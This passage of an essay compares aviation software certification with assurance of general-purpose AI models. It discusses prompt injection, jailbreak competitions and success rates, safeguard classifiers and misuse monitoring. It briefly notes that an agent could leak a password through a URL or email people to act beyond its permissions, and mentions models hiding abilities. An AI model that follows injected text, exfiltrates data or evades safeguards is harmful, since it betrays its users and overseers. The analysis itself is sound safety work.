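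A safety net of this kind works only if engineers already have a table of the right answers for every situation. ACAS X has such a table, which the network compresses. If some of the table's advice is bad, the safety net will reproduce it. The runway finder and the weight estimator have no such table.

An ordinary monitor requires less, but somebody still has to define an unsafe output in terms that a simple program can check. This is fairly easy for collision avoidance, because the program can calculate where the advised turn would take the aircraft and reject the advice if it leads too close to the other aircraft. For the weight estimator, a program can reject a weight below that of the empty helicopter or above the permitted maximum. But if the network estimates 7 tonnes for a helicopter that weighs 9, both figures may be within that range, in which case the check won't catch the error.

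The runway finder's output is even harder to check. A program could reject four corners that don't form the shape of a runway seen from the air, but it might accept a taxiway beside the runway, which has nearly the same shape. Daedalean's prototype leaves that check to the pilot.

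## What level would a general-purpose model get?

A general-purpose model would get a level only as part of a product. Engineers assign levels according to what happens when a function fails, and the model has no stated function until someone builds a product around it. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what task a system supports, what decisions it may influence and what it should not be used for, before discussing how to approve it. The same model could need level D in one product and level A in another, and for some products engineers could not complete the first step of the assessment.

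### Answering a mechanic's questions

Suppose an airline gives its mechanics a language model with access to the maintenance manuals. A mechanic describes a fault, and the model finds the relevant passages and suggests what to check. This function is narrow enough to assess. If the model gives no answer, or an absurd one, the mechanic loses time. The dangerous failure is a plausible wrong answer, such as a torque of 80 newton metres for a flight-control bolt that needs 180.

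The severity of the error depends almost entirely on the checking that follows. It does no harm if the mechanic looks up the figure in the approved manual before using it. But if the mechanic trusts the model and nobody else inspects the bolt, the bolt could come loose in flight, and the worst effect is catastrophic. Because the program runs on the ground, it would be a tool and have no DO-178C level, and EASA might not require approval as long as people check everything it produces.

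Relying on mechanics to keep checking the model's answers requires an assumption about people, like Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Suppose the model answers 10,000 questions a year and gets 1% wrong. If mechanics check 95% of the answers, about five wrong answers a year get through. Mechanics might trust a better model, one that gets only 0.2% wrong, so much that they check only half of its answers, and then about ten would get through.

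Lufthansa Group has investigated an assistant of this kind with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract, which EASA (2025) describes as a way to explore real-life solutions with industry. The agenda for EASA's AI conference in Cologne lists a presentation of the project on 28 August 2025 (EASA, 2025). EASA's account of the conference reports no findings from the project, so it is evidence of interest and not of an accepted method. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists troubleshooting support among concrete uses of AI in aviation.

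Some developers build checking into the design. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model and incident reports to suggest combinations of hazards to safety analysts. An expert reviews every suggestion before it enters any document used for certification. The paper places the tool at AI level 1A, the lowest level at which a person uses the AI directly. The expert's review can remove bad suggestions, but it may not reveal hazards the model left out.

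### Advising a flight crew

Companies also want to put such models in the cockpit. Airbus signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and its first applications are documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. FOR-DEC AI, the aid for comparing options that Ryan reported on, is also meant for the cockpit, and its maker emphasises that the pilot still decides. The German Aerospace Centre has assessed how another digital assistant, from the EU-funded JARVIS project, affects pilots' awareness, workload and decisions in three phases of flight, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*.

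Leaving the decision to the pilot keeps the AI level low, but the assurance level can still be high. In 1989, one engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 failed and the crew shut down the other one. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. A model that told a crew to shut down the wrong engine could contribute to the same outcome. The manufacturer would have to classify that failure as catastrophic unless it could show that pilots would reliably notice it.

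If crews may ask the model anything, engineers have to consider the most dangerous question a crew could ask. A wrong answer to it could be catastrophic, so the model needs level A, which is above EASA's initial limit for learned components.

The manufacturer could narrow the function instead. Suppose the model only picks one of 200 approved checklists, and conventional software displays the text. The model can't change the text, and it can make only 39,800 different mistakes (200 right checklists × 199 wrong ones that could be shown in place of each). Engineers could sort these mistakes into groups and classify each group. Most would probably be harmless, because a checklist usually begins with the condition it is for, and the crew would see that it didn't match. The manufacturer could remove the few dangerous checklists from the model's options and leave the crew to find those in the usual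 way.

A high test score would not lower the level a model needs, because the level depends on what a mistake could cause. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents built on language models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. Such tests help to show whether a model is good enough, but a model that picks the right procedure 99% of the time needs the same level as one that does so 70% of the time.

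### An open-ended agent

Suppose the same model runs as an agent with internet access. Its user may ask it to book a hotel, fix a company's website or research a disease, and it chooses its own steps. The only function the engineers can write down is "do what the user asks". They can't list the ways this can fail or the effects of each failure, because both depend on the request. They also have no flight phases to go through.

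They could try listing the agent's permissions instead. They would assume that the model might produce any output, and work out the worst thing the surrounding system would let that output do. This works for the checklist adviser and for an agent that can only spend up to €100 from a prepaid account, since the worst that agent can do is waste the €100 or buy the wrong thing.

Internet access is much harder to bound, because even a short list of permissions allows effects with no obvious limit. An agent that may only read web pages can still send information out by putting a stolen password in the address of a page it requests. An agent that can send email can ask people to do things that it isn't allowed to do itself.

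If the engineers give up and call the worst effect catastrophic, they learn little, because that class would include both an accident at one chemical plant and a pandemic. In aviation, the class begins at two deaths, and the number of people on board and nearby on the ground limits how bad a single crash can be. Millions of people may also use copies of the same model, so one flaw could do harm in many places on the same day.

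EASA's draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03, excludes general-purpose systems. A post on mefby.vercel.app says the guidance covers AI built for specific jobs in defined contexts, and quotes it as putting artificial general intelligence "outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". The same post reports that large language models are explicitly in scope, and that developers may use off-the-shelf ones, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. These two positions are compatible if scope depends on the job rather than the model. A language model that picks checklists would be in scope, and the same model running as an open-ended agent probably would not.

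That leaves open what anyone should require of the model itself before it has a specific use. At least four answers are possible, but none does what an assurance level does.

### A level for each application

The EU AI Act comes closest to aviation's practice because it regulates AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. For example, it classifies a program that screens job applicants as high-risk, but places no requirements on most AI systems. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of what the model's developer intended.

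The EU AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must all document their models for the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Some models count as posing systemic risk, and the act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, look for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

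A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet these duties, roughly as DO-178C does for aircraft software. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of its commitments. A developer has to say who oversees the systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Those people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the report, these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. They concern the developer's organisation and are the same whether customers use the model for cabin lighting or for medical advice.

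Rating the application makes sense for the mechanic's assistant and the crew adviser, but the evidence is hard to provide. The company that builds the application has to answer for a model it did not train, and it may know little about the training data. If it uses the model over the internet, the model's developer may also replace it with a new version, and the old test results would no longer apply. By contrast, an avionics maker that buys a component expects the supplier's development records and a fixed version.

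The act's scale is also coarser than aviation's, with one high-risk category where aviation has levels A to D. Because the act rates systems by their purpose, the mechanic's assistant may count as having no safety function, even if a wrong answer could contribute to a death.

The open-ended agent fits this scheme worst because it has no single purpose. It may match none of the high-risk uses until somebody gives it a specific purpose. Until then, it is governed mainly by the duties for general-purpose models, which do not assign a level.

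### Level A for everything

A more cautious answer is to assume the worst use. If nobody restricts what a model does, it might end up in a function whose failure is catastrophic, so it should meet the standard for that function from the start.

No developer of a general-purpose model could comply with level A, because even a small neural network can't meet its objectives for traceability and structural coverage in any useful way. Requiring level A would amount to a ban on general-purpose models, even for jobs where a mistake does no harm, and people who favor a ban can argue for one directly.

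Aviation sets a system's level by the worst use that its approved design permits, not the worst use conceivable. A passenger's film player may be level E even though somebody could wire it to the flight controls, because the manufacturer shows that the design has no such connection and the regulator approves only that design.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers has some control over what customers do with it and can withdraw access. It has almost no control over a model whose weights anyone can download, so the case for assuming the worst use is much stronger there.

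Level A would also do nothing about deliberate misuse, because the process is designed to find errors, and a model that correctly answers a poisoner's question has not made one.

### Grades of capability

The largest AI developers already grade models without reference to an application. They set capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses "critical capability levels". One covers models that could give a group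 with modest resources enough help with weapons of mass destruction to add substantially to the expected harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. The policy's first version came closest to aviation's levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced this with a substantially different policy that drops the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic still describes the policy as voluntary, and the AI Safety Levels now appear in an appendix.

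These thresholds differ from failure conditions in what they classify:

| | Failure condition | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What people classify | The effect of a failure of a stated function | An ability of the model, or the developer's rate of progress |
| When the harm occurs | Usually when the equipment works badly | Often when the model works well, for the wrong person or goal |
| Who classifies | The manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | The developer |
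| What follows | Fixed objectives and often a limit on probability | Safeguards that the developer judges sufficient |

A capability threshold measures how much harm a model could do or help with, regardless of the model's function. Aviation has a rough equivalent in the FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, which lets a manufacturer build software to level C even if its failure would be catastrophic, as long as the aircraft is a light one with a single piston engine. The same failure in an airliner requires level A. The regulator therefore adjusts its requirements to how much harm the whole aircraft could do, but it also classifies each failure, while AI developers mostly have only a grade for the whole model.

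The grade can also be hard to attach to a particular product. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents from November 2026. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it believes the model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the system card is about a model and the filing is about where the company's research is going. Aircraft manufacturers don't have to assign an assurance level to their rate of progress.

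The developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to two of them since the previous report, the one on AI research and one on new biological and chemical weapons. An aircraft manufacturer that wanted to redefine "catastrophic" would need the regulator to change its rules. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold that nobody had tried to apply before, and Anthropic's policy does provide for external reviewers, with procedures for choosing them and deciding what they can access.

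The August report is closer to a safety argument than to a list of objectives. Its section on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not want, rests on eight main claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which corresponds to claiming that a functional hazard assessment has left nothing important out. Boeing's assessment of MCAS failed to meet that standard, even though an aircraft has far fewer functions to assess than a general-purpose model.

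The report also considers how the models are used. It treats harm from Anthropic's internal use separately from harm through customers, and considers catastrophic misalignment less likely to cause harm through customers. A capability grade alone was not enough to judge the risk, so the company also had to ask where the model runs and what it can access.

### A declared domain

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in 2023 that AI developers adopt the operational design domain, a concept engineers first used for self-driving cars. People would then assess a system's hazards within its declared domain. She objected to treating a model's agreement with human values as safety, because safety engineers examine what harm a particular system can do in a particular setting.

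The domain for the mechanic's assistant might be limited to questions in English from licensed mechanics about one type of aircraft, using the current edition of its manuals and excluding the flight controls and engines. Engineers could then plan tests as they do for the runway finder. If they divided the questions into 40 aircraft systems, ten kinds of task and five ways of describing a fault, there would be 2,000 combinations. Testing each with 100 questions would require 200,000 questions. If an expert needs three minutes to mark an answer, marking them all would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people.

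If none of the 200,000 answers is dangerously wrong, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the model would give dangerously wrong answers to fewer than 3 ÷ 200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000, questions, provided the test questions are independent and resemble the ones mechanics will ask. That would be reasonable evidence for a modest level, but far from enough for a function whose failure could be catastrophic. Nobody could even draw up the 2,000 combinations for the unrestricted model.

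A domain defined by the subject of a question is harder to enforce than one defined by altitude and daylight. The runway finder's software can check the time and altitude and turn the guidance off when either is outside its limits. The assistant would need a way to tell whether a question is about the flight controls, and a mechanic may describe a stiff control column without using the words "flight controls". The program that decides this might also be a learned system that makes errors.

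The model's other abilities also remain in its weights, because nobody can reliably deactivate them. A developer can block outputs outside the domain, but then safety depends on the block working.

Khlaaf's proposal turns a general-purpose model into a component with an intended function, which a hazard assessment can then evaluate. For the first two uses, it is probably the most practical answer. But the assessment does not cover the same model when someone else uses it, and a company that sells a model for its generality has little reason to declare a narrow domain.

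### Components that aviation approves without a fixed function

A good objection to this is that aviation already assures components, some of them at level A, whose developers don't know what the components will be used for.

An operating system shares a computer's processor and memory among other programs. Its developer can't know whether those programs will draw a map or move the rudder. The FAA has a scheme for such reusable software components. The developer meets as many DO-178C objectives as it can without knowing the aircraft, and documents the component's functions, interfaces and limits, and the objectives left to customers. If the FAA accepts the component, later projects can reuse the evidence. The "level A for everything" approach works for LynxOS-178, an avionics operating system that has gone through this process. Its developer chose level A in advance so that customers could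 use it for any function.

Aircraft used to have a separate computer for each function, but newer aircraft often run several programs on a shared computer. DO-297, published in 2005, explains how to get such a platform approved in stages: first the platform's modules and each program, then the combination, and then its installation on the aircraft. Level A and level D programs can share a processor if the platform isolates them from each other.

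Suppose that in every tenth of a second, the platform gives 40 milliseconds to the flight controls, 30 to the displays and 10 to a maintenance logging program. If the logging program gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes its own 10 milliseconds and the other programs still get theirs. It also can't write to their memory. These guarantees hold whatever the programs do, so an engineer can test and analyse them without knowing what the logging program is for.

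The third case is the tools that developers use to write or check software. A compiler can translate any program, but the programming language's rules define what each program means, so developers can compare the output with a right answer. DO-330, which covers tool qualification, has five qualification levels. A tool's level depends on the level of the flight software and on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that writes level A code that nobody verifies needs the strictest level. A tool that could only fail to detect an error usually needs one of the two least strict. Developers often don't qualify their compilers, because they test the object code instead.

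The same reasoning lets engineers use a general-purpose model to write flight software without qualifying it, provided people review and test the code as they would a programmer's. If the model also writes the tests and judges the results, there is no independent check, and somebody would have to qualify the model. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

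Qualification requires a statement of what the tool is supposed to do. A model's weights provide one complete specification, because they determine by exact arithmetic the score it gives to every possible next word. Engineers could use this specification to show that a copy on an aircraft's computer behaves like the original, as Valot and colleagues did for smaller networks, but they could not use it to check whether an answer about a bolt is right.

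Engineers can also guarantee the form of a model's output. Conventional software can ensure that the model picks one of 200 checklists, or that every sentence it quotes appears in the manual. These guarantees hold for every question, as an operating system's do, but they come from the software around the model. They don't ensure that the model has picked the right checklist or quoted the relevant sentence.

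Some developers publish long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These are closer to requirements, and testers can write tests from them. But they use ordinary language and cover situations that nobody has listed, so people often have to judge whether an answer complies. A test also shows what the model did with one request, and a slightly different wording may get a different result.

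The most useful specification a model could meet today is probably statistical and tied to a domain. For example, a developer might promise that for questions about one set of manuals, the model finds the right passage at least 99.9% of the time. A supplier could sell such a component with a data sheet, as operating system makers do, but a customer with different manuals would have to measure the rate again. By contrast, if a platform keeps a faulty maintenance log from disturbing the flight controls, little new evidence is needed to show that it will do the same for a faulty weather display.

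## What if someone is trying to make the system fail?

DO-178C and the safety assessment behind it deal with accidents. Parts wear out, programmers make mistakes, ice blocks a probe and pilots react late, but nobody involved wants the aircraft to crash. The inputs come from weather, terrain and other traffic, and nobody chooses them to exploit a case the engineers missed. The FAA acknowledged this gap in its proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), where it found its airworthiness regulations, including section 25.1309, "inadequate and inappropriate" for the cybersecurity weaknesses of connected aircraft.

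### How an attacker changes the arithmetic

A system's calculated probability of failure is the sum of *p(x)* over all the inputs it gets wrong, where *p(x)* is the probability of meeting input *x*. An attacker who finds one of those inputs and can deliver it can make its probability whatever they want, without causing the system to get any new inputs wrong.

Suppose the runway finder is badly wrong on only one image in a trillion. At ten images a second, it would meet such an image about once in 28 million flight hours, which is less often than the limit for a hazardous condition allows. A test on 100,000 images would have about a one-in-ten-million chance of including one. But if somebody works out what such an image looks like and paints the pattern on a roof near the runway, every approach may include it. Testing measured the average error correctly, but that average can't be used to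 estimate this risk.

Declaring an operational design domain doesn't help much either. The aircraft can encounter the painted roof in daylight, in good visibility and at a permitted altitude, so every parameter is within its range. A program that flags unfamiliar images might catch it, but that program is usually a learned system too, and the attacker can look for a pattern that gets past both.

Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they can be physical objects as well as digital files. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. An image classifier then mislabeled it as a different sign in 85% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car, though a driver would still have recognized it as a stop sign.

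An attacker can weaken redundancy in the same way. In the FAA's example of a hidden failure and a second one, an attacker who can cause the second at will has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the combination, because that is the chance that the first is already present. If the attacker can cause both, the combination occurs every time.

A mathematical proof that covers every input still holds against an attacker, because it doesn't depend on who picks the input. The isolation between programs on a shared aircraft computer holds too. But a proof about a collision-avoidance network covers only how the network responds to the positions it receives. If those positions are false, even a program with no errors will calculate a sensible manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft that isn't there.

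### Aviation's separate rules for attacks

Aviation handles attacks through a separate set of standards, applied alongside the safety assessment. DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out the security process for a new design, DO-356A (ED-203A) gives methods and guidelines for carrying it out, and DO-355 (ED-204) covers aircraft in service. EASA accepts all three as a means of compliance.

EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes the main steps. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection, how an attacker could reach it, and what a successful attack would do to the aircraft. It then judges how difficult the attack would be with the existing protections. Severity and difficulty together determine the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer adds protections and repeats the assessment.

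Suppose an attacker could replace the airspeed display's software from a maintenance laptop. The worst effect would be catastrophic, and the risk would be unacceptable if anyone who borrowed the laptop could do it. The manufacturer could make the display reject software without a valid digital signature. The attacker would then also need the manufacturer's secret key, which would make the attack much harder but no less severe.

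Nobody has to state how many such attacks will happen per flight hour. The FAA's proposal calls for an analysis of how likely exploitation is, but EASA's guidance treats likelihood as the inverse of how difficult exploitation is. Whether a threat is acceptable also depends on the aircraft. EASA notes that a threat with a major effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

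The signature check is a security measure, so it needs assurance too. According to the software-testing company LDRA, DO-356A has security assurance levels from 0 to 3, with 3 the most demanding. These are separate from DO-178C's levels A to E. EASA expects the manufacturer to evaluate its protections through analysis, reviews, robustness tests and, when necessary, tests from an adversary's point of view. DO-178C has no objective for adversarial tests, and its robustness tests are meant to find mistakes rather than ways to break in.

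The protections mostly work by keeping people out. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has addressed the risk of attacks on large aeroplanes through special conditions, issuing 68 between 2013 and 2022. These generally require the manufacturer to isolate the aircraft's systems or protect them from unauthorised access, to prevent malicious changes, and to have procedures to maintain these protections. The FAA's list of possible entry points includes maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks and software that mechanics load in the field. The FAA leaves deliberate physical damage, such as cutting an aircraft's wires, to other agencies.

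EASA added equivalent requirements to its certification specifications in 2020. The FAA proposed to do so in 2024, but by June 2026 it had not sent a final rule for White House review, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

The manufacturer's protections depend on how well the airline looks after the laptops. Part-IS, the European rule on information security in aviation organisations, sets requirements for managing that kind of risk. It became fully applicable on 22 February 2026. It covers airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and training organisations, among others (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*). Mumford (2026) points out in *EASA’s New Cyber and Data Risk Rule for Operators in Europe* that it is a management system rule and adds no requirements for avionics. An organisation has to show that it understands its cyber risks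 and manages them like other operational risks.

All this makes sense for systems that can be closed to outsiders. But some aircraft systems have to accept input from outside, and two of them show what happens to the safety assessment when that input is hostile.

### False satellite signals

Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out, and the receiver stops giving a position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, and the receiver may give a wrong position with no warning. Neither requires access to the aircraft. The FAA's definition of an electronic attack excludes jamming, although its list of possible entry points includes GPS data.

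Boeing installed monitoring software on 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) reports that between June 2024 and May 2025 these aircraft made 305,510 flights and recorded a GPS problem on 90,532 of them, or about 30%. Most of the affected flights lost the signal, and about 19% had errors in position or altitude, which is roughly one in 18 of all flights. No designer would have predicted that rate from the reliability of GPS receivers. These are long-haul aircraft, and many of their routes pass near conflict zones, so the rate for all airliners could be quite different.

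The aircraft's navigation computers check GPS against other sensors, but Murphy, who works for Boeing, says these checks were designed for signal failures and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Many functions use the GPS time and date without any check. Only 77% of flights with a time or date error recovered from it before landing, compared with 92% for all symptoms.

Aircraft systems are also less independent than they look. Stanisak and Musmann (2026), in *GNSS Anti-Jam Systems for Civil Aviation*, list a dozen that reuse the GPS position or time, including terrain warnings, the autopilot, cockpit clocks and datalinks. Inertial navigation, which tracks movement with sensors inside the aircraft, ought to be an ideal backup, but some aircraft have a cheaper hybrid version that needs regular corrections from GPS, so a false signal can corrupt both GPS and inertial navigation.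 Stanisak and Musmann say most pilots don't know this. In their view, crews can handle each resulting failure without serious consequences, but several at once can noticeably reduce safety margins.

Stanisak and Musmann trace the weakness to certification standards, which contain no mandatory requirements or tests for unlawful interference. The standards have even slowed the remedies. Some antennas can ignore signals from the direction of a jammer, but no civil standard covers them. Their company, Aerodata, got EASA's approval for one by comparing the risk of using uncertified equipment with the risk of losing GPS. They describe it as the first approved use of this technology in a civil aircraft.

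How dangerous GPS spoofing is remains a matter of judgment. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, rated its effect on flight safety as "extremely significant". Stanisak and Musmann say that most reported spoofing produces positions so implausible that crews notice. But a careful attacker could in theory steer an aircraft off course, possibly with catastrophic results. So far, pilots have stayed safe largely because the attacks were crude and because they could use radio beacons on the ground, but a manufacturer cannot count on crude attacks in a safety assessment.

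Regulators can't always see the attacks either. In 2022, spoofing around Dallas delayed more than 230 departures, according to *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) by the GAO, which audits US government agencies. The GAO found that the FAA can't detect such interference in real time and can investigate only after someone reports it.

### The advisory on TCAS

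TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, exchanges radio messages with other aircraft and times their replies to measure distance. It does not check who is replying. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports that the designers of even the newest versions did not have security in mind. Using a test system in a laboratory, the researchers were the first to make a certified TCAS order a manoeuvre to avoid an aircraft that did not exist.

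On 21 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published an advisory about two flaws. The first lets an attacker make false aircraft appear, and the second could let an attacker turn off the system's instructions to pilots. An upgrade fixes the second, but there is no fix for the first, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-9310* (2025) classes as reliance on untrusted inputs. CISA thought either flaw was unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory, and Shieff (2025), in *DC False Alerts*, found no indication that anyone had exploited the second.

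Pilots can't safely become more sceptical of TCAS, because it is the last protection when everything else has failed, and crews have died after ignoring it. Its planned successor, ACAS X, must remain compatible with it, so Longo and colleagues expect TCAS to stay in use for decades. They also cite simulated attacks on ACAS X with theoretical success rates between 44% and 79%. None of the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would have prevented these attacks.

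A few weeks after the advisory, several aircraft approaching Washington National Airport received false collision warnings. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), there were ten instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned landings, and the FAA traced the signals to a Secret Service system for countering drones. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The incident showed that a transmitter on the ground can produce false instructions in airliners carrying passengers, though it apparently wasn't an attack.

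Separating safety from security works reasonably well for a flight-control computer, which an attacker has to break into first, but badly for any system that accepts messages from unknown senders. Developers may meet every objective for the level assigned to TCAS software, even though neither the level assignment nor the objectives cover the most likely source of a false instruction.

### Security for learned systems

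A camera accepts whatever is in front of it, so many learned systems, like TCAS and GPS, can be attacked through their inputs. Someone who can alter the training images or their labels can also change the network's behaviour without touching the aircraft, and a reviewer would not find the change by reading the weights. Access controls can protect the developer's own image files, but they do less for images collected from elsewhere.

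In its 2024 concept paper, EASA already asks developers to identify and address the security risks that machine learning introduces, but there is still no accepted way to show compliance. ED-324/ARP6983 leaves security to a separate report, which was still a draft in EUROCAE's latest listing. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, that report is meant to cover both new designs and systems in service. Like the committee's 2021 statement of concerns, it will describe problems, and requirements would have to come later.

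The limits on early learned systems offer some protection in the meantime. Fooling a system that advises on cruise altitude wastes some fuel, and a pilot can check a runway finder's output by looking out of the window.

### When the users type the inputs

Frontier models have almost no perimeter. Anyone with an account can type anything, and customers pay mostly for that ability. Some users want help with a crime. Others are victims of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in web pages or emails and an agent that reads them may follow those instructions. Prompt injection is much like spoofing, because the system can't reliably tell a genuine message from a planted one.

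Published results show a clear gap between average and worst-case performance. In spring 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and a little over 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, even though the overall success rate was about 3%, which might sound tolerable for a component with a minor failure condition. Larger or more capable models were not much more resistant.

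Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025, can be used to check how the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Attempts at prompt injection | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
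| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The model did better than the formula predicted, presumably because some of its defences held however often the attackers tried. That is encouraging, and the competing models in the same comparison did worse. Still, a developer who quoted only the first row would be very misleading about the risk from an attacker who can keep trying for an afternoon.

Safeguards against deliberate misuse have become stronger, but none has held. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works across many harmful requests, in every system they had tested, though finding one was taking longer. For biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. The International AI Safety Report of February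 2026, written by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, likewise found that harmful outputs had become harder to obtain but that users could still sometimes get them.

These numbers come from people who were trying to help. They had time limits, and some had a developer's cooperation, which a criminal would lack. But nobody knows whether a more determined attacker would have needed seven hours or one. Developers have since released newer models, so the figures are better evidence about the problem in general than about any model on sale today.

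### Limiting access and monitoring use

Aviation's first defence would be to limit who can use the system. Suppose one user in a million intends serious harm. A service with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while one with 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of having any. Vetting could reduce that further. A developer can therefore restrict the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced help with virology, to vetted customers. It can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, and vetting the whole public would be expensive and unpopular. Vetting also doesn't protect a customer's agent from a malicious web page.

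Limiting the actions available to the model is often more effective. The adviser that picks one of 200 checklists can't do anything else, whatever an attacker gets it to read. This protection doesn't depend on estimating the attacker's skill, and it would hold even if the model acted against its developer's intent. But it only suits applications that don't need the model's generality.

Monitoring can help catch attackers because they usually have to try many times. A developer that runs the model on its own computers should notice seven hours of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and it can close the account. The FAA can't monitor GPS spoofing in the same way, so AI developers are better placed than aviation here.

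Monitoring is hard because attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them seriously malicious, and its monitor catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 99 real ones. People, or a second program that makes its own errors, would have to review them all. Closing an attacker's account also can't retract a dangerous answer the model has already given.

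### Certifying the safeguard, or measuring the attacker's cost

Engineers could also treat the safeguard as the function to certify. Unlike "answer anything," "refuse to give meaningful help with making chemical weapons" is a defined task with failure conditions. Developers can write requirements for it, and testers can check those requirements.

Anthropic tried something close to this in early 2025, with separate classifiers that check requests and answers against written rules. On 10,000 test prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised the model's refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. The company then invited the public to defeat the classifiers, and four of the 339 participants got past them at all eight levels of the challenge.

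Defining the safeguard's function makes its required level clear. If a failure could contribute to many deaths, the safeguard must meet level A, but it is a learned system, and EASA will initially accept those at level C at most. A developer also couldn't easily claim credit for combining two weaker safeguards, because the model and the classifier receive the same request, and an attacker will choose one that defeats both.

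Tests of safeguards can also overstate how well they work. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities examined 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Testing against a fixed list of old attacks is a bit like testing a runway finder on its training images, because neither test shows how well the system handles new inputs.

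The remaining option is to measure the attacker's effort, which is closest to what DO-356A already does. The UK institute measures it in hours of expert work. Those hours can be compared between models, and nobody has to guess how many terrorists there are. A developer could set a target, such as 1,000 expert hours for the most dangerous requests, and pay outsiders to attack the system.

Such a measure estimates the cost of the best attack anyone knows about, so a better attack can make it wrong in a day. TCAS is an example. Researchers had tried to attack real equipment for years, and in one attempt the response was more than 1,000 times too slow. An assessor could reasonably have rated the attack as extremely difficult. Then Longo and colleagues succeeded with equipment of a kind that costs around $10,000.

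The measured effort can also be misleading because it applies only to the first attacker. That person needs seven hours, but if they publish the method, the next thousand people will need almost no time unless the developer blocks it first. Developers of hosted models can do that in days, whereas airlines will be flying with TCAS for decades. EASA expects manufacturers to reassess their aircraft when unforeseen threats appear. For a frontier model, that would mean repeating the measurement whenever somebody finds a new attack, and accepting that the last result may have become out of date before anyone noticed.

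## Do a frontier model's tests predict its behaviour in use?

When a regulator accepts test results for aircraft software, it assumes that the tested software is the software that flies, that it behaves the same in tests as in service, and that the test conditions resemble those in service. Each assumption is harder to justify for a frontier model.

### Is the tested version the one people use?

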